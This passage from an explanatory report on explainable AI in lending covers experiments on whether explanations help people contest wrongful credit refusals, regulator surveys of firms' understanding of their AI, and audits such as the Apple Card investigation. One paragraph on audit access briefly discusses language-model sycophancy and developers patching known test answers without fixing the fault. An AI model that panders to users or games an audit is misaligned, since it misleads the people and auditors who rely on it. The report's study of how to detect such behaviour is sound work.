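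A survey of 197 data scientists then compared normal charts with charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names, so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident in the model, but they thought the explanations just as reasonable and were no less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready for use. Participants read the GAM's charts more accurately than SHAP's, and with less mental effort.

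### Applicants who could challenge a refusal

The largest of these experiments on credit decisions comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine applying for credit. Each person saw five decisions made with an algorithm's help and chose whether to accept or challenge each one, earning money for correct answers. Two decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals.

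The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four explanations. The comparison group saw all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants, but nothing about how the algorithm used it. The second group saw which features the algorithm used, how important each one was and in which direction it counted. The third group saw both kinds of information, but only for the features the algorithm used. The fourth group saw the same explanation as the third, plus the exact decision rule.

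| Outcome | Data | Features | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged a refusal based on incorrect data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged a refusal that relied too much on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged a refusal that ignored relevant features | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Called the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
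| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

(The last three columns give the difference from the comparison group in percentage points.)

The incorrect data was a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have, much like the paid-off debt in our applicant's file. Nearly everyone caught this error, because the explanation contradicted the applicant's profile. The other two errors were harder to see. In one, the algorithm refused somebody who earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of their available credit, because it based its decisions only on debt collection accounts. Adding this rule to the combined explanation made people 12 points less likely to challenge the refusal. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who know the rule check whether the algorithm followed it, and forget to ask whether the rule is sensible.

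The results for each type of error are more useful than the overall score. Someone who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal would have scored 80%, because three of the four refusals were wrong. At a real lender, most refusals may be right. The researchers also counted a refusal as wrong if it disagreed with their own prediction of missed payments, and it wasn't unreasonable for a participant to think a debt collection account was reason enough to refuse.

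The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show that explanations are worse than nothing. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a lending study with laypeople, included such a group. Participants followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time without an explanation, 62.5% with one based on features, and 70.9% with one consisting of predicted outcomes. These are results from a pilot, and participants varied a lot.

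### Why satisfied readers can do worse

In the FCA experiment, the groups that did worse were more likely to feel well informed. A company that chose its explanation by surveying readers would therefore have picked one that led to worse results. This doesn't prove that the individuals who felt well informed were the ones who made the mistakes.

Readers can be satisfied with an explanation and still perform poorly, because an explanation can be clear and seem complete while leaving out what they need to notice to catch an error, such as an income the system ignored. A clear explanation also gives them little reason to look for what is missing. Decision rules are especially satisfying because readers can check the case against the rule and get a definite answer.

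Readers also rarely find out when they were wrong. An applicant who accepts a wrongful refusal never learns of the mistake and would probably still rate the letter well. People may also judge a tool by its reputation. One of Kaur and colleagues' participants reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing (not) to know*, found that explanations lowered people's confidence in themselves only when they revealed that the AI's logic differed from their own. This can correct overconfidence, but it can also make people who are doing well doubt themselves. Confidence, in other words, partly reflects whether the reader and the system think alike, and they may both be wrong.

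This gives the lender a bad incentive. If it adds the decision rule to its letters, applicants may be happier with the information and contest fewer wrongful refusals. Managers would probably take the higher satisfaction scores and fewer complaints as signs that the letters had improved.

### What finance professionals want

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025. They asked each person to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. Interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as requirements for any system, while ease of understanding determined whether people would use it.

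Several interviewees said that SHAP wasn't intuitive for business users. One showed SHAP charts to a team used to regression coefficients and had to translate them into simple categories, such as whether a feature's effect was linear or inverse. Another used language models to make Shapley values easier to read, and a third stressed that somebody has to keep checking such output by hand. Time was also a constraint, since financial crime investigators had one to three days to clear a case, and one interviewee thought nobody would use a tool that took an hour to answer.

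These views come from a small, mostly European sample, and Evite and colleagues rightly didn't run statistics on the rankings. The interviews are good evidence about why explanations go unread, but the researchers didn't measure whether the translated charts led to better decisions. The FCA results suggest that the business team might have been pleased with the charts even if their decisions didn't improve.

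### When explanations improved decisions

Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make the advice easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with an AI's help. In one experiment with hard mazes, half the participants saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw highlights on the maze. Following a route drawn on a maze to see whether it hits a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. Few explanations of credit scores offer a check this simple. The same experiment compared bonuses of 1 cent and 50 cents per correct maze, and people relied less on wrong answers when the bonus was bigger.

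The most relevant evidence for the lender's reviewer comes from field experiments with people who evaluate microloans. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu had evaluators make their own decision, see the algorithm's recommendation, and then decide again. They varied how much information evaluators had about the borrower and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. The final decisions were better than those made by either the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

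According to Lu's own summary in *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, the rationale reduced the benefit of working together when evaluators had little information about the borrower and increased it when they had a lot. Lu told ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), that evaluators who saw the rationale got better at choosing when to disagree with the algorithm, though they didn't disagree much more often. They improved because they could spot cases where the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed to contradict each other. As a result, they wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the decisions worse.

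*1 + 1 > 2?*, by Lu and Zhang (2025), reports a similar pattern at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators achieved a significantly lower default rate than the algorithm alone when they had both extensive information and explanations, but did not improve on it when they had only one of the two. Two of the same researchers worked on both papers, so it would be good for another team to repeat the result with a different lender.

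This need not conflict with the apartment experiments, where extra information about the model seemed to get in the way, because the loan evaluators benefited from knowing more about the borrower. Someone who knows the case well can test the rationale against it. The FCA's comparison group also saw the fullest data and did best. However, none of the FCA's groups saw both the full data and the algorithm's logic, the combination that worked for the loan evaluators.

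People also have to want to see the explanation. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as loan officers and use an AI's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans. According to Recruiting News Network, the study recruited 2,512 participants online. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not white, participants were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This tendency faded if the explanation was presented as purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden.

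In a second experiment, Chan found that people undervalued explanations even when the explanations added to what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. So if a lender pays its reviewer according to loan performance and makes the explanation optional, the reviewer may seldom open it.

### Very few experiments with auditors

Very few experiments on explanations have involved auditors, and hardly any have involved compliance staff or regulators. The closest is *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022), which varied how specific an explanation auditors received for a complex estimate and whether it came from a human specialist or an automated system. Auditors given a less specific explanation thought the evidence through less and made judgements that suggested an aversion to the algorithm. This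 suggests that a vague explanation can make an auditor dismiss good evidence. But the experiment tested how far auditors rely on a specialist's estimate, not how well they find faults in a deployed system.

Recent work fills little of this gap. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) reports on an experiment in which auditors received the same advice from a valuation specialist who had relied on AI either more or less, but the explanation didn't vary. Gonzalez and Amo plan to vary both explainability and accuracy in a fraud-detection task, but they propose to measure trust, so even a clear result wouldn't show whether anyone caught more fraud.

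### A better test for auditors

A useful test would give auditors real work that contains known faults. Suppose the lender prepares 60 refused applications and plants a fault in 12 of them. Three include an outdated debt, three have a letter that gives the wrong reason, three use a field that acts as a proxy for foreign birthplace, and three have a reviewer's approval that took four seconds, according to the log. The last three test whether auditors can judge a control, here the human review, in addition to the model.

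All the auditors would get the files and logs, and a random half would also get the explanations. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) uses this kind of comparison in a loan-approval experiment. One group has no AI, another gets the AI's prediction without an explanation, and four more get different types of explanation. The prediction-only group makes it possible to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

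The lender should then measure:

- The share of each type of fault that auditors find, since the FCA results show that an explanation can help with one type and hurt with another.
- False alarms. An auditor who passes every file would be right 80% of the time here, and one who rejects every file would find all 12 faults.
- The time taken, because an explanation that saves an hour without reducing accuracy is still worth having.
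- Whether auditors are more confident when they are right. If they are equally sure of their good and bad judgements, their confidence tells a manager nothing.

Some auditors should get explanations that belong to other applicants. If they approve as many files as auditors who get the right explanations, and cite the wrong ones in support, they aren't checking explanations against the evidence, and the right explanations probably aren't contributing much either.

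What auditors know about the data also matters for the birthplace files. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compares loan predictions biased through gender itself with predictions biased through a feature correlated with gender. Only some participants were told about the correlation. An auditor who sees "university" at the top of a chart has little reason to suspect gender bias unless someone has told them that university and gender are correlated. The lender could test this by giving half its auditors a table of such correlations.

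Auditors should also record a judgement before they read the explanation, as participants in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) did before they saw the AI's advice on a loan. The lender can then see which judgements the explanation changed, and whether it corrected mistakes or introduced them.

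## Surveys of how well organisations understand their AI systems

Most evidence about how well organisations understand their AI systems comes from surveys. A survey can cover hundreds of companies that would not let researchers examine their models. But the answers are self-reported, and they depend on who responded for each company, which systems that person had in mind and how they interpreted the question.

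The Bank of England and the FCA have run the most useful series of surveys, covering UK financial firms in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. Neither body has a product to sell, but the firms know that their regulators will read the answers, which gives them a reason to seem in control of their AI systems.

### What firms reported in 2024

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), written jointly with the FCA, reports survey results from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. The regulators asked each firm to describe its understanding of the AI it had deployed, whether built or bought. In response, 46% reported "partial understanding" and 34% reported "complete understanding".

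According to the relevant chapter of the report, these percentages cover only firms that were using AI or planned to within three years. Those firms were 85% of the 118 respondents, or about 100, so about 46 firms reported partial understanding and 34 complete understanding. The report's summary attributes the figures to "respondent firms", which sounds like all 118 and would give 54 and 40 instead.

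About 12 of those 100 firms weren't using AI yet, although the question was about AI already in operation. The two published answers add up to only 80%, so about 20 firms presumably gave another answer or none. If those 20 included all 12 firms without AI, then 52% of the firms using AI had partial understanding and 39% had complete understanding. The published figures don't show whether this is so.

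The same survey found that 81% of firms using AI, or roughly 70 firms, applied an explainability method. Feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%) were the most popular, and over half of firms used three or more methods. But only about 34 firms claimed complete understanding, so at least about half of those with an explainability method did not. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that many firms don't assume that using an explainability method means they understand the model. The 81% also seems to include any firm that uses a method on at least one system, so the median firm, which had nine uses of AI, would count even if it ran SHAP on only one of them.

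Firms also rated constraints on their use of AI. For "appropriate transparency and explainability", 16% called it a large constraint, 38% a medium one and 25% a small one, 79% in all. If the 79% and the 34% who claimed complete understanding of their AI are shares of the same group of firms, at least 13% of the group gave both answers. Those answers may be consistent, since a firm can understand all the AI it uses by avoiding anything complicated. In that case, the figure for complete understanding partly reflects firms' caution about what to buy.

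### How precise is 46%?

Suppose the 100 firms had been a random sample of all UK financial firms using or planning to use AI. The usual margin of error for a percentage p from n firms is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54/100) ≈ 0.10

The true figure could therefore easily be anywhere from 36% to 56%. (The 1.96 sets the margin so that about 95% of random samples would produce a range containing the true figure.) The range for complete understanding is about 25% to 43%.

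These ranges overlap, so it is worth checking whether partial understanding really was more common than complete understanding. Each firm that gives one answer can't give the other, and the margin for the difference has to allow for that:

1.96 × √((0.46 + 0.34 − 0.12²)/100) ≈ 0.17

The difference is 12 points, give or take 17. Even if a sample of this size were perfectly random, the two answers could still be equally common among all firms. Results for one sector would be much less precise. With 19 insurers, the margin of error on a figure near 46% is about 22 points.

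The sample wasn't random. UK banks made up 42% of the respondents, far more than their share of regulated firms. The margin-of-error formula accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, not for differences between the firms that answered and those that didn't. A survey ten times as large would have a margin of about 3 points, but it could still be wrong by 20 points if the firms most worried about their AI hadn't responded.

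### Why 2026 is not the next point on the line

The regulators published their next survey on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. Participation was voluntary. In July, the law firm Burges Salmon's notice *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) encouraged all firms to respond by the end of the month.

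This time the regulators asked firms how they reach a sufficient understanding of their high-materiality systems, roughly the ones that matter most to a firm's customers, decisions and finances. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 77% of firms cited deep knowledge for systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party systems, for which 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements.

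| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How well does the firm understand its AI? | How does the firm reach a sufficient understanding? |
| Systems | All AI, built or bought, in one answer | High-materiality systems, with separate answers for in-house and third-party ones |
| Kind of answer | A level of understanding | One or more ways of reaching it |
| Firms | About 100 of the 118 | Probably at most the 105 that completed the full questionnaire |
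| Main results | 46% partial, 34% complete | Deep knowledge: 77% in-house, 24% third-party |

Comparing the 34% with the 24% or the 77% doesn't show whether understanding has fallen or risen, because how well organisations understand their AI systems is a different question from how they reach that understanding.

The 2026 wording also presupposes that a firm's understanding is sufficient, so firms report only where it came from. A firm with a poor understanding can still truthfully answer that it relies on its vendor. The results therefore don't show what share of firms understand their systems well enough.

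Repeating the 2024 question word for word wouldn't have produced a reliable trend either. DIGIT reports the regulators' caution that differences in respondents and scope limit direct comparisons. The technology has also changed. Foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots) were 17% of the uses firms reported in 2024, while generative AI made up 56% of the systems reported in 2026. These categories aren't identical, but a firm describing its AI in 2026 probably had quite different systems in mind from the credit and fraud models of two years before.

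News coverage has presented the 2026 answers as a better measure of understanding than they are. Wraight introduces them by saying that firms "understand third-party systems less well than their own". In *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) says that only 24% of firms have a deep understanding of these systems and that 81% rely *mainly* on their suppliers' assurances. But these percentages add up to 105%, so if they have the same base, at least 5% of firms gave both answers. And a firm that didn't choose deep knowledge might have tested the bought system thoroughly without knowing much about how it works inside.

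Firms that didn't finish the questionnaire could affect the result more than sampling error does. DIGIT reports that 86% of the 196 respondents, or about 169 firms, used AI, so at least 64 firms with AI did not complete the full survey. Suppose all 105 firms that completed it use AI and answered this question, so that the 24% that cited deep knowledge of third-party systems represents 25 firms. If none of the other 64 would have cited it, the true figure for the 169 is 15%. If all of them would have, it is 53%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the usual margin of 8 points covers only sampling error.

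The gap between 77% and 24% is much better evidence than either figure alone. Largely the same firms answered the same question about both kinds of system at the same time. If they overstated their understanding, they probably did so in both answers, and sampling error can't explain a difference of 53 points. The gap also fits the 2024 report, which attributed the lack of complete understanding largely to third-party models. It seems safe to conclude that UK financial firms know much less about the AI they buy than the AI they build, though nobody can say how much they know about either.

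### What relying on the vendor involves

"Vendor assurance and contractual arrangements" can mean different things. If the lender's contract provides compensation when the scoring model breaks the law, the lender may recover some money after a lawsuit, but it learns nothing about why the applicant was refused. A clause that requires the vendor to announce every change to the model is more useful, because the lender then knows when to retest its refusal letters. A right to rerun old decisions is better still. The 81% figure doesn't separate firms that negotiated all of these terms from firms that only kept the vendor's marketing material.

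Relying on a vendor can be sensible, because the people who built the scoring model know more about it than the lender's staff and can spread the cost of good tests over many customers. But the vendor's assurance covers only its own product, not the bureau's feed or the lender's cut-off. The vendor also has a reason to reassure the lender, because it wants to keep the customer.

Firms seem to know this is a weak point. Wraight reports that 54% of respondents had difficulty applying model risk management principles to vendors' models, and 49% had difficulty overseeing systems that third parties supply or materially influence. Yet only 34% called limited transparency a major constraint on adopting third-party AI, fewer than the 40% who cited security and resilience. Many firms seem to buy systems they find hard to oversee. Third parties supplied 53% of high-materiality systems in 2026, compared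 with 35% in 2024, though the same caution about changed respondents applies.

A firm could make up for some of this by monitoring how a system it bought performs. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms that completed the full 2026 survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic reviews of their systems. A lender that relies on its vendor's assurance and monitors nothing itself could not tell when the assurance stopped being true.

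Official supervision of big technology suppliers doesn't give organisations the understanding they lack. The Treasury has designated four cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle) as critical third parties, and regulators were due to start overseeing them in July 2026. Wraight explains that this oversight focuses on resilience, and that financial firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers. It may help keep the lender's scoring model running, but the lender still has to find out for itself why the model gives high scores to the self-employed.

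### Polls of professionals and executives

Outside finance, most figures come from organisations with something to sell. ISACA (2026), an international association for professionals in IT audit, security and related fields, polled more than 3,400 of them worldwide. It found that 43% were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators.

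The respondents weren't a random sample of professionals, let alone a sample of organisations, so the figure is less reliable than its margin suggests. The formula gives less than 2 points because so many people responded, which makes the figure look far more reliable than the Bank of England's. Ten people from one large bank might have answered, and nobody from a thousand small firms. The 43% is a share of people, so it doesn't show that 43% of organisations could explain an incident, or even that they believe they could.

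The question also combines two abilities and two audiences. An organisation might investigate well but explain its findings badly, or satisfy its own directors but not a regulator who wants to see the logs. A respondent who sees such a difference has to average it into one answer.

ISACA describes the same 43% in different ways. One of its press releases calls it "high confidence" and adds that 27% had little or no confidence. ISACA's European results suggest that "high" overstates it. Of the 681 people questioned in February 2026, 42% were confident but only 11% were completely confident, so about three quarters of the confident group had chosen the weaker answer.

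Nobody tested the further claim in the European release's headline, that many organisations "could not explain what went wrong afterwards". The first half of the headline, about how quickly organisations could halt an AI system in a crisis, has a similar problem. On that question, 59% of respondents said they didn't know, but a privacy specialist who doesn't know may work in the same organisation as an engineer who does. The answer is still worrying, because in an emergency it matters whether people know whom to ask, but it describes how knowledge is spread within organisations more than how much they have in total.

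ISACA benefits if confidence looks low, because it offers courses on AI and a certification in auditing it. Its European release concludes that organisations need professionals with the expertise to evaluate AI risk. This interest doesn't make the poll wrong. However, a firm answering its regulator benefits from appearing to understand its AI well, so the two sources probably err in opposite directions.

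Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, has worked with the pollster Harris on a survey about tracing AI decisions. Grant Thornton, which sells audit and advisory services, has asked executives about passing an audit of their AI. Like ISACA, both have an interest in finding a problem that their services could solve. Their questions aren't interchangeable with ISACA's or with each other.

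Our lender's answers could easily differ. If its log is good, it can trace the refusal from the bureau's record to the letter, even if nobody knows why the model turned that record into that score. It could also pass an audit of its controls without knowing this, provided that its staff followed the policies. But it might fail to explain an incident that involved the vendor's model, because the vendor had since replaced that model. Three polls, each asking about a different one of these abilities, could correctly report 80%, 60% and 20% for the same group of lenders.

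A 2021 survey by the research firm Corinium and FICO, which sells decision-making software, reported that 65% of companies couldn't explain how their AI made specific decisions. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how well companies understand the systems they use now.

### One answer for a whole firm

An organisation's answer to a survey about its AI system reflects the judgement of whoever fills in the form. At a lender, for example, that might be a compliance officer who has a complete file from the vendor and chooses "complete understanding". The lender's only data scientist has read the same file, knows what it leaves out and would have chosen "partial". A firm could therefore improve its score by giving the survey to someone who knows less.

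Responsibility for AI was widely spread in the 2024 results. Among firms using or planning to use AI, 72% held executive leadership accountable for it, 64% developers and data scientists, and 57% the business areas that used it. Most firms named at least three accountable people or bodies. Knowledge is probably spread similarly, and the published results don't specify whose knowledge the 46% and the 34% describe.

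A Bank of England official told MPs, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that the survey suggested "management understanding is imperfect at the moment". The Bank's Tom Mutton added at the same hearing that this applied perhaps especially to models from third parties. Both statements are very likely true, but the survey asked about the firm's understanding, not management's. A firm might have answered "partial" because its engineers were unsure about a model that its managers did not know about.

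A single answer also has to cover every system the firm uses. In 2024, the median number of AI uses was 9 overall, but 39 at large UK banks and 49 at large international banks. Suppose a firm has a 90% chance of completely understanding each system, independently of the others. Then 39% of firms with 9 systems could truthfully claim to understand all of them completely (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39), but less than 2% of banks with 39 systems could, even though they are just as likely to understand any given system.

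Surveys could therefore show a decline in understanding just because firms use more AI systems. In 2024, firms expected the median number to rise from 9 to 21 within three years. On the same assumption, the chance of complete understanding would fall from 39% to 11%, even if firms understood each system as well as before.

Counting firms also doesn't show how unevenly they use AI. Wraight reports that almost half of the firms in the 2026 survey had ten systems or fewer, while the ten firms with the most had 43% of all systems. The 24% that cited deep knowledge of third-party systems could include most of those ten firms or none of them. A regulator worried about how many customers face a poorly understood system would need the share of systems, or better still of decisions, rather than the share of firms.

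The word "complete" is also ambiguous. It could reasonably mean that someone can say what each system is for and who runs it, that the firm can explain any single decision, or that it knows what happens inside the model. By the last standard, hardly any user of a large language model could honestly claim complete understanding, and neither could the developer. The 34 firms that chose this answer must have had an easier standard or much simpler systems in mind. Both are plausible, given that gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees) was the most common type of model in the survey, at 32% of uses.

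### Confidence before anyone has to explain

Even with a precise definition, people are poor judges of how well they understand how things work. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of familiar devices, such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Participants rated their understanding lower after they had to write out, step by step, how some of these devices work. Rozenblit and Keil called this effect the illusion of explanatory depth.

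The illusion was far stronger for explanations than for facts, procedures or the plots of stories. People who don't know the capital of a country tend to notice as soon as they try to recall it. They can miss the gap in their understanding of a lock because they have seen the key go in and the bolt move, and seldom have to explain what happens in between. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people mistake what they could work out with the object in front of them for what they already know.

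The surveys of organisations record only the first rating, which people give before they have to explain anything. The lender's managers see a dashboard every morning and have a thick folder from the vendor, so they may well feel that they know how the scoring works. Professional data scientists can be overconfident too; those in Kaur and colleagues' experiment were confident but missed more than half of the planted problems.

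There are two reasons not to apply the finding too directly. The participants had to rely on memory, while an organisation can look things up, and a lender that can find the right page within an hour does in some sense know what is on it. The illusion was also strongest for devices with visible parts, and a neural network has no visible parts, so managers may be more modest about it than about a lock. (A colourful chart of the most important features might undo this, but nobody seems to have tested that on managers.)

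The 34% is more likely to be too high than too low. Firms had a reason to impress their regulators, and they weren't asked to explain anything before answering. The main reason it could be too low is that experts may avoid the word "complete" because they know the limits of their understanding.

### Questions that would test knowledge

A better survey would ask firms to use their understanding as well as rate it. The regulators could take a firm's list of high-materiality systems, draw one at random and set a few tasks. For the lender's scoring system, they might be these:

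1. Trace a decision. The regulators choose one refusal from the last quarter. Within two days, the lender has to produce the complete record of it, from the bureau's data to the reviewer's decision.
2. Predict the system. The lender gets ten past applications with one change to each, such as half the debt, and writes down whether the system would still refuse. Then it reruns them. Half of the changes should reverse the decision, since otherwise a lender could do well by always predicting the same outcome. Someone tossing a coin would get eight or more right only about 5% of the time.
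3. Name a weakness. The lender says which applicants the model is least accurate for, and the regulators compare the answer with the records of who repaid.
4. Date the last change. The lender says when the vendor last altered the model and what the lender tested afterwards. The vendor can confirm the date.

None of these tasks depends on what "complete" means, and someone else can check each answer. They also test different people. The lender's engineers may do well on the second task and badly on the fourth, because only the purchasing department receives the vendor's notices. If the systems were drawn at random, the regulators could also use the results to estimate the share of systems that firms understand, after giving more weight to firms with longer lists.

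For bought systems, the regulators could split the answer "vendor assurance and contractual arrangements" into four: the vendor's own statement, a report by an outside tester, the firm's own tests, and a right to rerun old decisions. Asking for the date of the most recent test would reveal even more, because a firm that last tested its model before the vendor's latest update is relying on the vendor, whichever answer it chooses.

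The questionnaire could keep its self-ratings and add a second rating after the tasks. The drop between the two would show how much the illusion of explanatory depth affects firms. Having each firm rate itself twice would need a smaller survey than comparing a group that rates first with a group that explains first. If the regulators split 105 firms in half for that comparison, they could only distinguish a difference of about 18 points or more from chance. They could also ask a risk manager and a data scientist at the same firm to answer separately. If the two often disagreed, published figures for "the firm's understanding" would mean very little.

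Some firms would rehearse. This would do little harm in the first task, because the only way to prepare to trace any refusal the regulators might choose is to keep good records of every refusal. It would be more of a problem in the third task, where a firm could memorise a suitable sentence, so the regulators would also have to ask for the evidence.

The greater difficulty is that these tasks take days, and 91 of the firms that responded in 2026 didn't complete even the existing questionnaire. Firms that can't trace a decision would probably be among the first to drop out of a voluntary survey, which would make the industry look better than it is. Regulators, unlike pollsters, can require firms to answer. A compulsory test of 40 randomly chosen firms would have a wide margin of error, up to about 15 percentage points, but the firms that understood their systems least couldn't opt out.

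## What auditors and regulators have been able to establish

Surveys record what firms believe about their AI systems, while an audit lets someone outside the team that runs a system request records, run tests and disagree with the team. Few audit reports are public, and many of the audits began with a complaint or a suspicion, so the reports can't show how often systems go wrong. They do show what outsiders found out and how much access they needed.

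### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can see. Besides black-box and white-box access, it describes grey-box access, which reveals some internal values, and outside-the-box access, which covers the documents, data and people around the model. The table applies this scheme to the lender.

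| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs, sees outputs | Halving this applicant's debt reverses the refusal; approval rates differ between groups | Why they differ; failures on inputs nobody tried |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as probabilities | How close the applicant was to the cut-off | How the model reached the probability |
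| White-box | All parameters and computations, and the ability to train the model further | What the score depends on inside the model; failures that ordinary tests miss | Where the data came from and why developers chose them |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, details of use, internal test results, help from staff | The training data had few self-employed people; the cut-off moved in January | Whether the running system matches the documents |

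The last row doesn't include the others. If auditors have every document but can't run the model, they can read that the lender tests its letters but can't test any themselves.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. An auditor can prove a failure exists by producing one, but no finite number of queries can prove there are none without further assumptions. Black-box access also hides which part of a system is responsible for its behavior. If a chatbot gives only harmless answers, the model may be harmless, or a filter may be catching the harmful ones. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

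Their example of what white-box access adds is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor could compare a model's answers to conservative and liberal users and find no difference, which covers only the questions asked. If a second program couldn't tell from the model's activations which users were which, that would be stronger evidence, because the model would have nothing to pander to. (The second program might also just be bad at reading activations.)

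*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it produces concrete evidence of how the system behaves in practice. The two papers mostly agree, since this one sets a minimum and the other argues for more access. But the quality of the evidence depends on which copy of the system the auditor queries. If the vendor supplies a test version of the scoring model, the auditor learns nothing about the bureau's outdated record or the lender's cut-off.

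Both sides of this argument have an interest in the outcome. Three of the paper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from wider access. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

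### Apple Card: outcomes for 400,000 applicants

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator, then read several thousand pages of records from Apple and from Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions. It also interviewed people who had complained and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, according to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

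The main tool was regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others fixed. A simple version would be:

credit limit = a + b × woman + c × credit score + d × income + …

The variable "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, so b is the average gap between the limits of women and men with the same score, income and so on. The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination or of unlawful disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking policy produces unequal results for a protected group.

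The sample was big enough. If half the applicants were women, chance alone would rarely produce a gap in approval rates of more than about 0.3 percentage points. The choice of which factors to hold fixed is more debatable. The department noticed that in some couples only one spouse was named on the mortgage. If that is usually the husband, wives will have thinner credit histories and lower limits, but b will stay at zero because the regression compares them with men whose histories are equally thin. The department warns that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate old inequalities. It published no coefficients, margins of error or list of variables, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis or see how much the results depend on the factors chosen.

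The department also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. In every case the bank could name the factors, such as debts, income or missed payments, and none was unlawful. This is a useful counterexample to the belief that nobody can explain a complex credit model, but it is weaker evidence that the named factors actually drove the decisions. The department judged that the decisions appeared consistent with the bank's credit policy, and a justification written afterwards would pass that check too. The published account does not mention any reruns of the model with the named factors changed.

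Customers had received much less information. American law required the bank to give reasons for a refusal but not for a low limit, and new cardholders had to wait six months before they could appeal. The department criticised the lack of transparency and the rushed launch, which had left the bank unprepared for results that surprised people. After the publicity, the bank reviewed the files of the entrepreneur's wife and of an Apple co-founder's wife, and within days raised both women's limits to match their husbands', although the original limits had evidently followed its policy.

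The bank later launched a programme that gives some refused applicants a list of steps and approves them for the card if they complete it. More than 70,000 people had joined by March 2021, and nearly 5,000 had been approved. Wachter and colleagues had proposed treating a counterfactual explanation as a promise, and the programme comes close to doing so.

### New York City's missing hiring audits

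New York City tried to make audits routine. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, which is under the 0.8 that American discrimination cases often use as a rule of thumb. But with so few candidates, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

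*Null Compliance* (2024) calls these audits disparate impact studies, because they measure only one type of bias, and only for race and gender. They don't test whether the tool picks good employees or show why it rejected a particular candidate.

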